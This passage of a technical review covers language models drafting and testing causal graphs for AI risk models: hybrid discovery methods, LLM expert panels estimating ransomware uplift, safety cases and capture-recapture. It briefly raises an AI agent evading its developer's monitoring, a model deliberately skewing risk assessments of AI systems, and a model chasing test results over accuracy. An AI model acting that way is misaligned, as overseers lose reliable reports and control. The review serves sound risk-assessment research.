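Even a good graph will fail some tests, because hidden causes affect real data and the tests are sometimes wrong. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) examined three graphs that specialists accept or have good reason to believe. The data violated 8% of the independences implied by the protein signalling graph, 22% for the cloud services graph and 50% for the car fuel consumption graph, so a team that required a graph to pass every test would have rejected all three.

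One test shuffles the variable names in a drafted graph while keeping its shape, then counts how many of the independences implied by each shuffled version are violated by the data. If more than 5% of the shuffled versions do at least as well as the original, the test treats the original as falsified. It first checks whether too many shuffled versions are Markov equivalent to the original, which would make the comparison uninformative.

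All three accepted graphs passed. In simulations using the same real data, the test usually rejected graphs whose Hamming distance from the accepted graph was at least half the number of true arrows. The test is therefore good for catching a bad draft but may miss a few wrong arrows. Eulig and colleagues describe a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)".

### Using data to complete a draft

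Some researchers use data to change the draft as well as test it. Srivastava and colleagues combined LLM-BFS with the PC algorithm. PC starts with every pair of variables connected. It removes the connection between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others, then works out as many directions as it can. In the combined method, PC can't remove a connection that the language model proposed, and it uses the language model's directions before working out the rest.

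On the Alzheimer's graph, the highlighted F1 was 0.67 for the combination and 0.54 for the model alone. In the full results, the combination scored 0.66 or 0.73, depending on the statistical test, and PC alone scored at most 0.51.

The gain came from finding missing arrows. The figures fit a draft with 13 arrows, nine of them right, and a best combined graph with 25 arrows, 16 of them right. The data therefore helped add seven true arrows and five false ones. The draft's four false arrows stayed because the method can't remove arrows, so it can help complete a draft but not check it.

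The data were also unusually well suited to checking a graph, because the researchers simulated them from the experts' graph. There were no hidden variables, and the independences in the data matched those in the experts' graph. Even with these data, F1 on the largest COVID-19 graph rose only from 0.05 to 0.07.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried pruning the combined graph by removing arrows based on their p-values, and F1 fell. But the paper describes sorting the arrows from lowest to highest p-value and removing those at the top of the list. Taken literally, this removes the arrows best supported by the data, so the drop in F1 is not good evidence against pruning.

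Experts' knowledge of which arrows to forbid was more useful, raising F1 from 0.67 to 0.70 on the bus-delay graph. Forbidding arrows because the language model hadn't proposed them did not help on the other graphs.

*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors* (Lyu, Turcan and colleagues, 2025) presents MosaCD, a system that uses data to determine which variables are connected and asks a language model only about the directions of those connections. It asks each question five times with the answer options in one order and five times in the other. It keeps a direction only if the majority answer is the same in both orders and doesn't contradict the statistical tests.

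With GPT-4o-mini, MosaCD averaged an F1 of 0.76 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 0.66 for the next-best method. About 5% of its starting directions were wrong, compared with 27% for PC. On the Alzheimer's graph, it scored 0.73 and PC scored 0.49. MosaCD can discard a false connection that a language model would have drawn, but it can't restore a true one that the statistical tests missed, which matters most when data are scarce.

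### Propose, test and revise

In *CausalFusion*, Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues at Amazon put a language model in a loop with statistical tests. The model drafts a graph, and a program reports which of the graph's implied independences the data violate, which arrows seem unnecessary and whether the graph fits the data better than shuffled versions do. The model then revises the graph and outputs a confidence score. The loop ends when the score reaches 0.80 or after five rounds.

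The researchers tested this on data about overloaded Amazon delivery stations, with a reference graph from the company's specialists, and on simulated data about an online shop. The table shows structural Hamming distances, where lower is better. LiNGAM is a statistical algorithm that assumes linear effects and noise that doesn't follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Delivery stations, first draft | Delivery stations, final | Online shop, first draft | Online shop, final |
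|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Nova Premier | 11 | 17 | 5 | 18 |
| PC | – | 25 | – | 20 |
| LiNGAM | – | 22 | – | 15 |

On the delivery data, testing halved the distance for Nova Pro, made little difference for Claude, and made Nova Premier's graph much worse. Casadei and colleagues found that Nova Premier prioritized improving the test results far more than the other models did. It was also fully confident in its delivery graph, which was the worst of the three. This is a good reason not to end the process just because a model is confident.

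The delivery reference graph has only seven arrows, so an empty graph would have a distance of 7 from it. Two of the first drafts scored only slightly better than that, and both statistical algorithms scored far worse.

The reference graph may be wrong too. It has no arrow between a station's package volume and its utilisation, although the researchers define utilisation as volume divided by capacity. Data would probably reveal this connection, and a language model that added it would lose a point. The missing arrow can't be the main reason for Nova Premier's decline, since its graph also got worse on the simulated data, where the reference graph was correct by construction.

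In one published exchange, a revision fixed an error but left a gap. The draft had an arrow from packages delayed upstream to overloaded hours at the station. The program flagged the arrow as possibly unnecessary, and Nova Pro deleted it. According to the specialists, upstream delays do cause overload, but through the backlog inside the station. The revised graph had neither arrow on that route, so it showed no effect of upstream delays at all.

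KaPatel and colleagues use a similar procedure. Their results on IT monitoring are relevant because system logs resemble the records that AI developers keep. Their graphs had an F1 score of about 0.7 for web servers and 0.82 for antivirus software, while the best statistical methods stayed below 0.5. But KaPatel and colleagues don't report how good the drafts were before testing, so we can't tell how much the tests contributed. The tests also cover only variables in the draft, so they can't restore one that the model dismissed as irrelevant.

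### Averaging two sources

Kitson and Constantinou treat the language models and the data as equal sources. For each pair of variables, each source gives probabilities for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, a connection of unknown direction and no connection. The language models' probabilities come from the 18 merged answers described earlier. The probabilities from the data come from running three statistical algorithms on several samples of 10,000 cases. The method averages the two sets of probabilities and adds arrows to the graph from the most to the least probable. It skips any arrow that would create a loop and any connection with a probability below 0.3.

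Suppose the data give a 40% probability to A → B, 40% to B → A and 20% to no connection, while the language models give 70% to A → B and 30% to no connection. The average is 55% for A → B, 20% for B → A and 25% for no connection, so the graph gets an arrow from A to B.

Across 26 networks, the average F1 was 0.57 for graphs drafted by language models, 0.66 for graphs learned from data and 0.76 for graphs that combined the two. The combined graph scored higher than both of the others on 22 networks. The graphs learned from data included 80% of the true connections, compared with 60% for the language models' graphs, but only 77% of those connections had the right direction, compared with 96% for the language models. Combining the two corrected 210 of the 312 true connections whose direction was unclear or reversed in the graphs learned from data.

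The improvement was smaller by Hamming distance, which averaged 22.3 for the combination and 24.7 for the data alone. Among the networks closest to engineering safety, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.61 for a nuclear waste repository but fell from 0.72 to 0.69 for earthquake damage to structures.

This method can't be relied on to catch a language model's false arrows either. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.3, a connection can stay in the graph if the language models give it a probability of at least 60%, even if every statistical algorithm rejects it. Kitson and Constantinou also used clean simulated data with every variable measured, and acknowledge that real data would probably be less informative. With 1,000 cases per sample instead of 10,000, the combined F1 was 0.67.

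### Which AI risk questions have the data

To test a graph, an analyst needs measurements of its main variables in the same cases. An analyst with data on phishing messages from one source and losses from another can't check whether AI use and success are independent among equally convincing messages.

The analyst also needs many cases. Distinguishing a success rate of 40% from one of 30% takes about 350 attacks per group, at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test the chain, the analyst would need all of those attacks to use equally convincing messages. Each additional yes-or-no variable the analyst holds fixed doubles the number of groups.

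Records of AI evaluations come closest to meeting these requirements. A developer can run an AI agent through the same simulated attack thousands of times and log whether it found a weakness, wrote a working exploit and triggered an alarm. The developer can also randomly assign a tool or safeguard to some runs, which helps determine the direction of some arrows. But a simulation has no real criminals or victims, so the arrows from access and motive to an attack, and from a break-in to financial loss, need other evidence.

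Incident databases record real harm, but they usually leave out attacks that failed or that nobody noticed. For example, the phishing database omits failed attacks made without AI. If it were built from the 1,000 attacks used to test the chain, the success rate for convincing messages would be 30% with AI and 100% without it, so the chain would fail its test even though it is correct.

Incidents are also rare. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) presents tests that use unusual events and limit how often a correct graph is rejected. Some need only a score for how unusual each variable's value was, but for these the limit is guaranteed only if the graph has at most one path between any two variables. Even the phishing graph doesn't meet this condition, because skill affects success both directly and through AI use.

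A team can't test a graph against attacks that have never happened. Records of ordinary incidents don't solve this problem, because they would contain little or no evidence of a route to a rare catastrophe. A program that looks for unnecessary arrows might flag the arrows on that route for deletion, so the team should require a reason other than missing data before removing them.

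## Trials of language models in AI risk modelling

Where data are lacking, the numbers in a risk model have to come from judgement. The ransomware study by Murray and colleagues comes closest to directly testing a language model's judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, estimated the same ten factors. People had already built the risk model's structure, so the study tested only how well a language model supplies parameters.

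### Nine experts and five personas

The estimators had to predict each factor's value if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. The modellers defined ability by the hardest task the system could solve in one of two test sets. One set, Cybench, contains 40 hacking exercises, and the other, BountyBench, uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers chose five tasks from each set, ranging from easy to hard.

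The experts made their estimates in two Delphi rounds, with an online workshop in between. Claude answered as five security experts with different backgrounds. For each factor, it received the baseline value, broke the hacking task into steps, judged how hard they were, and made a first estimate and then a final one. The modellers gave Claude only one round because a second had not noticeably changed the quality of its estimates.

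Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. When the modellers combined all the factors, the experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because Claude and the experts both saw the baseline values before answering. For example, if the baseline chance of moving through a network is 65% and the experts raise it to 70% for attackers with AI, an estimator that ignored the AI and repeated the baseline would be only 7% too low. Claude's 6% difference from the experts is good evidence of skill only if repeating the baseline values would have produced a clearly larger error.

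The five personas also disagreed with each other less than the experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that this could reflect either genuine agreement or personas that were too similar. The experts' estimates of total risk had longer tails at higher levels of AI ability, but Claude's did not. Longer tails make sense at those levels because nobody has yet seen attackers with such systems.

### How modest differences multiply

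Two of the ten factors are counts (attackers and attempts per attacker), two are dollar amounts (the ransom and the cost of recovery), and the other six are probabilities. Most of the factors are multiplied together, so errors in the same direction compound.

Suppose a language model estimates all six probabilities at 6% below the experts' values. Its estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds is then 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.69 times theirs. If it also estimates both counts at 70% below theirs, its number of attacks is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times theirs. Its expected number of successful attacks is therefore 0.69 × 0.09 ≈ 0.06 times theirs, or about one-sixteenth, although no single estimate differs by much more than a factor of three.

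The comparison also depends on averages, which a few extreme answers can dominate. The experts' distribution of total risk was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. Suppose eight of nine experts think AI triples the risk and one thinks it multiplies the risk by 200. Their mean is (8 × 3 + 200) / 9 ≈ 25. A language model that answers 3 agrees with eight of the experts, but its answer is about an eighth of their mean.

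Something like this may have happened in the trial. Murray and colleagues say Claude's estimates were consistent with those of the more conservative experts. They had seen the same pattern in earlier experiments, which Quarks and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation*, a companion piece on validating the method. Murray and colleagues call those findings initial and warn that Claude may systematically underestimate total risk.

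A team could check the product by also asking the same panel to estimate the total directly. The direct estimate would avoid multiplying errors, but it would not show which factors the panel disagrees about.

### Risk that falls as AI improves

Some of Claude's estimates seemed inconsistent with each other. The prompt described an imagined AI system that could solve the named task and every easier one, so a system that could solve a harder task should help attackers at least as much. For some factors, however, Claude gave a lower estimate for a harder task. As a result, the total risk based on Claude's estimates sometimes fell as AI ability rose, whereas the total based on the experts' estimates always rose.

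Murray and colleagues offer several explanations. Claude may have responded to a task's relevance to the attack rather than its difficulty, or it may have judged difficulty better than the modellers did when they ranked the tasks. The experts also saw all the tasks side by side, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

In two of the team's nine scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, Claude estimated that total risk was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The reasons it gave were that AI tools would cause friction and could mislead their users. This is possible, but attackers who found a tool unhelpful could stop using it.

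The shape of Claude's ranges also contributed. For quantities, the modellers fit a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose a baseline estimate of the number of attackers has 10 as its most likely value and limits of 1 and 40. Its mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. A language model then raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a narrower range of 8 to 14. The mean is now (8 + 4 × 11 + 14) / 6 = 11, a fall of 19%, even though the language model predicted more attackers. Asking the language model for a multiplier on the whole baseline distribution would avoid this problem.

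### The same study with other language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz co-authored the original study. Each model played five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The personas made estimates, read a summary of the panel's views and then revised their estimates. The exercise took about 11 minutes per model, whereas the human study took weeks or months. It cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude.

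Both models' probability estimates were again close to the experts', but their counts differed enormously. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI system.

| Panel | Attacker groups | Attempts per group per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

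Claude Opus 4.1 predicted 13 times as many attacks as the experts and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1. Language models therefore don't all give low estimates as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and a team can't correct for its low estimates by scaling every model's answers up. The written reasons don't explain the gap, since both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different estimates.

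The ransom estimates also differed, but because the experts and most of the personas interpreted the question differently. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. The experts answered for victims who pay, so they started from $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model included victims who pay nothing, so they started from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. That interpretation fits the wording, but the researchers didn't intend it, and using it in a risk model with a separate factor for the chance of payment would count the 30% twice.

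Lorenz and Fritz then clarified the question and ran it again. These are the first-round medians:

| Panel | Weakest AI, original question | Weakest AI, clarified | Strongest AI, original question | Strongest AI, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $180,000 | $575,000 | $220,000 | $700,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $175,000 | $575,000 | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Experts | $550,000 | – | $750,000 | – |

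Most of the gap disappeared. A starting figure of $165,000 is exactly 70% lower than one of $550,000, and 70% is also the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report for quantities. The same misunderstanding may have affected their trial, although they used a different model and different prompts.

A reviewer could easily have missed the problem, because Claude's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found that figure only in the record of the model's intermediate reasoning. Discussion made the problem worse, because the one Claude persona that had read the question as intended saw that its estimate was unusually high and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000.

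The choice of language model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the panels had seen the summaries, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A team that wants to know how uncertain an estimate is should therefore compare the first answers of several models, because agreement among personas after a discussion is a poor guide to that uncertainty.

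### The experts as a yardstick

All these comparisons use the experts' answers as the standard, but nobody knows how many ransomware groups a future AI system would create. The nine experts were a convenience sample, and some of their answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

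Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another.

A model's close agreement with a group of experts may depend on which experts the researchers recruited. In the team's earlier pilot study on malware, two panels of experts answered the same questions, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was only 5 points from one panel, so it must have been at least 11 points from the other.

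Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and had the models estimate it from other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points, while using the other agents' average was off by 12 to 20 points. But the true value fell inside the personas' plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Ranges that are too narrow would make a risk model look more certain than it should.

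This test is also easier than answering the questions in a risk model, because an estimator can place an agent between a slightly weaker one and a slightly stronger one. It has no similar cases to compare when it estimates how many criminals will adopt a future AI system.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose using language models as estimators after validating them against human experts. They have done this for one of their nine scenarios. Claude supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight, and one expert checked them for implausible values. Their finding that AI increases the risk of phishing more than that of the other attacks therefore depends on Claude's estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

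### Effect sizes on a given graph

Published causal models with effects estimated from data provide a yardstick that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, used seven such graphs, on subjects ranging from muscle wasting to food security. For each variable, they gave a language model its direct causes, with units and ranges, and had it write an equation:

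Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Each β after the first is an effect size, the amount Y changes when its cause rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Llama models, and GPT-5.4 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They ran every test 25 times with the randomness setting at zero.

The three larger models still gave different answers from run to run. On the muscle-wasting graph, Gemini ranked the effects on one variable correctly in every run, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.64 correct rankings per run. On the food security graph, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.96 and Gemini 0.50.

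Yamaoka and colleagues focus on whether a model gets the order and relative sizes of the effects right, because the raw error depends on the units of measurement. A model that estimated every effect at ten times its true size would get a perfect score on these measures. In a risk model, the same mistake could determine whether an AI system appears to cross a safety threshold.

The researchers also added four false arrows, one at a time, to a graph about spending. An ideal estimator would give a false arrow an effect of zero. Each false arrow made Gemini and both Llama models less accurate about relative effect sizes, but made GPT-5.4 more accurate, and it isn't clear why. Extra arrows do little harm when an analyst has plenty of data, but the results for the other three models suggest that they can do real harm when a language model supplies the numbers. If a language model both drafts the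 graph and estimates the effects, its tendency to draw too many arrows could therefore make both the graph and the estimates less accurate.

### Causal chains from a document

The trials so far all started from a structure that already existed. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, describes a system that drafts one. Marx built it for a three-day hackathon and demonstrated it on a public policy report about biological risks. It works in four stages:

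1. A language model reads the document and writes short causal chains. Each has one source of risk, one to five intermediate steps and one harmful outcome.
2. A program looks for steps in different chains that have similar meanings. One prompt to a language model proposes a shared name for a pair, and another scores from 0 to 10 whether they really are the same. The program merges them if the score is at least 8 and the result contains no loop.
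3. A language model estimates the probability of each step, given that at least one of its causes has occurred, and the cost of each outcome in dollars.
4. A simulation combines the estimates, and the program ranks the steps by importance.

Merging the separate chains into one graph can create routes that were in none of them. Suppose one chain runs from a stolen password to account access to a fraudulent payment, and another runs from an unpatched server to account access to deleted backups. After the program merges the two middle steps, the graph has a route from the stolen password to the deleted backups. That route may be a real danger that the document omits. But if the password belongs to a junior employee who can't touch the backups, the route is false. The merged graph treats what happens after account access as independent of how the attacker got in.

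These extra routes multiply quickly. If ten chains with different sources and outcomes share one merged step, the graph has 10 × 10 = 100 routes through that step, 90 of which were not in any of the original chains.

Giving each step a single probability is another simplification, because it treats any one cause as enough even when a step needs several together. If a step needs two independent conditions that each hold half the time, it is possible in 25% of cases. The simulation would treat it as possible in 75%, unless the language model had lowered the step's probability to compensate.

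Marx ranks the steps in three ways. Betweenness is based on how many of the shortest routes through the graph pass through a step, and it needs no probabilities. Birnbaum importance is the difference in expected harm between a world where the step occurs and one where it doesn't. The expected value of partial perfect information is how much an analyst could reduce expected harm by learning a step's true probability before choosing a safeguard.

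Suppose safeguard A would leave an expected harm of $10 million. Safeguard B is equally likely to leave $4 million or $20 million, depending on a probability that nobody knows. Without more information, the analyst should choose A, because B's average is $12 million. If the analyst could learn the probability first, they would choose B when it would leave $4 million and A otherwise, for an average harm of $7 million. The information is worth the $3 million difference from choosing A, so it might justify a new test of AI systems.

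These rankings could help a team decide which steps in the graph to study next, but they don't cover routes missing from the graph. The betweenness scores also grow as the program merges more steps, and Marx found no clear rule for when to stop merging.

Marx checked only one part of the draft, the merging, using pairs of phrases that mean the same thing and pairs that don't. Marx is not an expert on biological risk, could not judge the quality of the causal chains, and recommends against basing decisions on the results. The project shows that software can turn a document into a complete risk model with very little human work, but it provides no evidence that the model is right.

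### Models built from news reports

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) start from news about AI incidents. They decide in advance what kinds of things the model can contain, including the AI system, its purpose, the organisation using it, the people at risk and the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act. They also take hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures from climate research. Their method extracts examples of these from the reports and attaches probabilities to the links between them.

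In one example, a personnel department uses an AI system to score job applicants. Errors in labelling the data lead to poor training, which causes the system to reject candidates it shouldn't. Some applicants are vulnerable because of their ethnicity. A fixed list of categories that includes vulnerability could remind an analyst to consider who is affected, which is easy to forget when drawing a chain of technical failures.

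The probabilities need more caution, because one aim of the method is to estimate how often a type of AI system occurs together with a hazard, and news reports are a poor guide to that. Suppose companies use 10,000 hiring systems, of which 100 discriminate. Newspapers report on 80 of those and on 20 systems that work properly. Of the systems in the news, 80% discriminate, compared with 1% of all those in use. Frequencies in the news also can't show which of two hazards causes the other.

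The researchers built a working prototype in ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic reasoning, and tested it against seven requirements. For example, users should be able to look up which hazards involve a given AI system and trace their causes. A tool can meet all seven and still contain wrong causal links, because the requirements cover what users can ask, not whether the answers are correct.

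None of these trials compares a language model's draft structure for an AI risk with one that experts drew for the same risk. The ransomware scenario would suit such a test. Researchers could give a language model only the description of the attackers, their targets and their methods, and check whether its factors and steps resemble those in the published version. They would need a language model that wasn't trained on that version.

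Researchers would also need more than one human draft of each model. For each of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had one expert review a finished baseline model. They acknowledge that seeing a finished model may have influenced the reviewers, and suggest that several experts could build their own models before looking for a consensus. Without separate drafts, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference between the language model's structure and the published one was an error or the kind of disagreement two experts would have.

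## When a drafted causal model is fit for safety cases, threat modelling and policy analysis

Until someone runs such a test, a team that wants a language model to draft an AI risk model has to rely on results from other fields. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where several conditions favour language models.

### From medicine to AI risk

Language models tend to be more accurate about causal claims that appear often in their training text. In medicine, the most common claims are usually well supported, because researchers have settled many causal questions with randomised trials and long-term studies, and many articles and textbooks explain the answers. AI risk has fewer settled findings. Much of the writing about it concerns systems that don't exist yet, and people may repeat a vivid scenario many times without learning anything new about how likely it is. A language model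 may therefore include a much-discussed danger and leave out an equally serious one that few people have written about.

Risk models are also hard to validate because there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, as Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But that limit can be loose. If a type of attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 years (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Thirty years without an attack would therefore only just rule out a risk of 10% a year, and wouldn't show whether AI will raise the risk in future.

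This problem may get worse. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also find it harder to observe attacks made without it, so they will lose the baseline they need to estimate uplift.

AI risks change quickly too. An arrow in an AI threat model can become wrong within months if a developer adds a safeguard or attackers get a better tool, whereas the arrow from smoking to lung cancer is as correct now as it was in 1960. Language models learn from text up to a certain date. For GPT-5.1, one of the models that Lorenz and Fritz tested, that date was September 2024, so the model had information about later attacks only if someone described them in the prompt.

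Accuracy scores from medicine are weak evidence of how accurate a drafted causal model will be in AI risk. The types of error are more likely to carry over, because a language model's tendency to draw too many arrows or accept whatever a prompt suggests doesn't depend on the subject.

Conditions also vary within a single risk model. Suppose an AI agent evades its developer's monitoring, steals a password, enters a hospital's network and encrypts its records, which delays treatment. Security researchers have documented the later steps in many ordinary attacks, so a language model has good material to draw on for those steps but much less for the first. Jackson and colleagues similarly observe that cybersecurity has established, though incomplete, catalogues of attacks, while scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no historical counterparts. A team could use one draft for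 the whole hospital example but should review the first step much more thoroughly.

### Using AI to assess AI

In AI risk analysis, unlike in medicine, language models resemble the systems they are helping to assess. Jackson and colleagues call this problem "epistemic circularity".

If a developer uses one language model both to list dangerous requests and to block them, any dangerous request that the model fails to classify as dangerous will be missing from the list and will also get past the filter. If the list and the filter came from independent sources and each missed 10% of dangerous requests, only 1% would escape both, compared with up to 10% when the same model does both jobs. A sufficiently capable model might also distort its answers deliberately, especially if it could infer that they would affect how people assess systems like itself.

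The evidence so far does not clearly show that models systematically understate the risks of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave low estimates of total risk in the ransomware trial from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but in a later trial Claude Opus 4.1 predicted far more attacks than the experts did. Two models are too few to rule out a bias, and both trials were about criminals misusing AI rather than AI systems acting against their developers' wishes.

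Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity is a reason to exclude language models, partly because human experts are scarce. They recommend using language models within a structured procedure such as a Delphi study. The procedure records every question, answer and reason, which helps reviewers find mistakes such as the misread ransom question. But it does little to reduce circularity, because every simulated panellist is still a language model.

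They also recommend combining language models with human judgement and other methods. This helps more, because people know things that the models don't, such as details of unpublished incidents they have worked on. But experts are a less independent source if they use a language model to prepare their answers. Human assessors can have conflicts of interest too, most obviously when they assess their own company's product.

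The most convincing reply is to test language models on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz also ran their hacking-benchmark test with the names of the agents and benchmarks hidden, to check whether the models' estimates depended on relevant information. On two of the three benchmarks, the correlations between predictions and results were −0.22 and −0.40, meaning that higher predictions tended to go with lower results. When the models had all the information, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, which suggests that the models relied heavily on what they had read about those AI systems.

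Passing such a test doesn't show that a model can answer questions further from the available data. Lorenz and Fritz also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 repeat a study in which experts predicted how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' median estimates were around 65 mm, roughly half the experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Circularity can't explain these gaps, because ice sheets have nothing to do with AI, so fixing it would not be enough to make language models reliable for long-range forecasts.

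These tests also cover only numbers. To test a causal model's structure, researchers could give a language model information up to a certain date, ask it for pathways to harm, and check whether its list includes the pathways in later incident reports. The language model's training would have to end before those reports came out.

### Safety cases

A safety case can fail because its causal model omits one pathway, even if the rest of the model is accurate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that safety assurance starts with identifying hazards, because the later steps involve reducing, monitoring or accepting the risks they pose. They add that it is unclear which hazards the developers of the most advanced AI systems should list. Some proposals for AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as those that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands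 of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who should decide. A language model can't settle this, because the answer depends on which harms people are willing to tolerate.

Completeness also has to meet a high standard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. It had seven components, all of which had to hold for the conclusion to follow. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires this much confidence in each:

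0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%

If the argument depends on a complete list of pathways and the team is only 80% sure that its list is complete, the team can't be more than 80% confident in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate lines of argument for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach. For example, a developer that gives its system only to a few vetted users depends less on having listed every way a criminal could misuse it.

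A language model can help by suggesting pathways that people have missed and by looking for defeaters, a task where models have had some success in engineering. But its draft should not count as evidence that the list of pathways is complete. The people responsible for the safety case must define which harms it covers, give a reason for each pathway they reject, and show that they have looked hard for others. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

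Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Language models could make this more common, because they can write a long, tidy document listing many hazards in minutes, and a reader might take its length as a sign of thorough work.

A model would need an extremely good record before a team could rely on it to include every serious pathway. Researchers could test it on systems that experts had analysed separately, using analyses the model could not have read. It would have to pass more than 400 such tests without a single omission to show, with 95% confidence, that it omits a serious pathway less than 0.7% of the time, which corresponds to the 99.3% above. Nobody has published anything close to this for AI risk. The experts' analyses would also have to be complete, because the tests could not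 detect a pathway that both the experts and the model had overlooked.

An incomplete causal model can still be useful. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

### Estimating what everyone missed

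A team can roughly estimate how much is missing by comparing two lists that people or models made separately, as in the earlier estimate for defeaters. This method is called capture-recapture. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces it to the biologists Petersen, who estimated numbers of migrating fish in 1896, and Lincoln, who independently did the same for waterfowl in 1930.

Suppose experts list 20 pathways to harm, a language model lists 18, and 12 pathways are on both lists. The model has found 12 of the experts' 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the pathways that exist, then its 18 are 60% of the total, and the total is:

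20 × 18 / 12 = 30

Together, the two lists contain 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different pathways, so about four are missing from both. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. A standard 95% confidence interval reaches about 35 pathways in total, which would leave nine missing.

The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to find a pathway the experts missed as one they found. That assumption fails if the model learned from the experts' writings. Suppose there are 40 pathways. A model that found 18 of them independently would share nine with the experts on average, and the calculation would correctly give 20 × 18 / 9 = 40. If the model has read the experts' papers, it might share 12 instead, which gives an estimate of 20 × 18 / 12 = 30. The experts and the model would have found 26 pathways between them, so the team would conclude that four are missing when the true number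 is 14. If the model only repeated the experts' 20 pathways, the estimate would be 20 and the team would conclude that none are missing.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* notes the key assumption that every item is equally likely to be found. As with the defeaters, this is rarely true, so the estimate is probably too low.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. Suppose three of the six pathways that only the model listed turn out to be impossible. The model's list shrinks to 15, the estimated total falls to 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, and only two pathways seem to be missing. The estimate is also too high if the team counts one pathway as two because the experts and the model described it in different words. Reviewers should therefore remove false items and match up duplicates before calculating.

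More lists would help. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), capture-recapture needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates of the number of defects in a software document. Four personas on one language model would be a poor substitute for four inspectors, because they would share most of their errors.

For a safety case, the method is more useful as a warning than as reassurance, because a small estimated gap may only mean that everyone searched in the same places. A large gap is still a good reason to keep looking.

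### Threat models

People often draft a threat model to find ideas for tests and defences. A false suggestion does little harm at this stage if someone can reject it quickly, while a single good one may reveal an attack nobody had considered.

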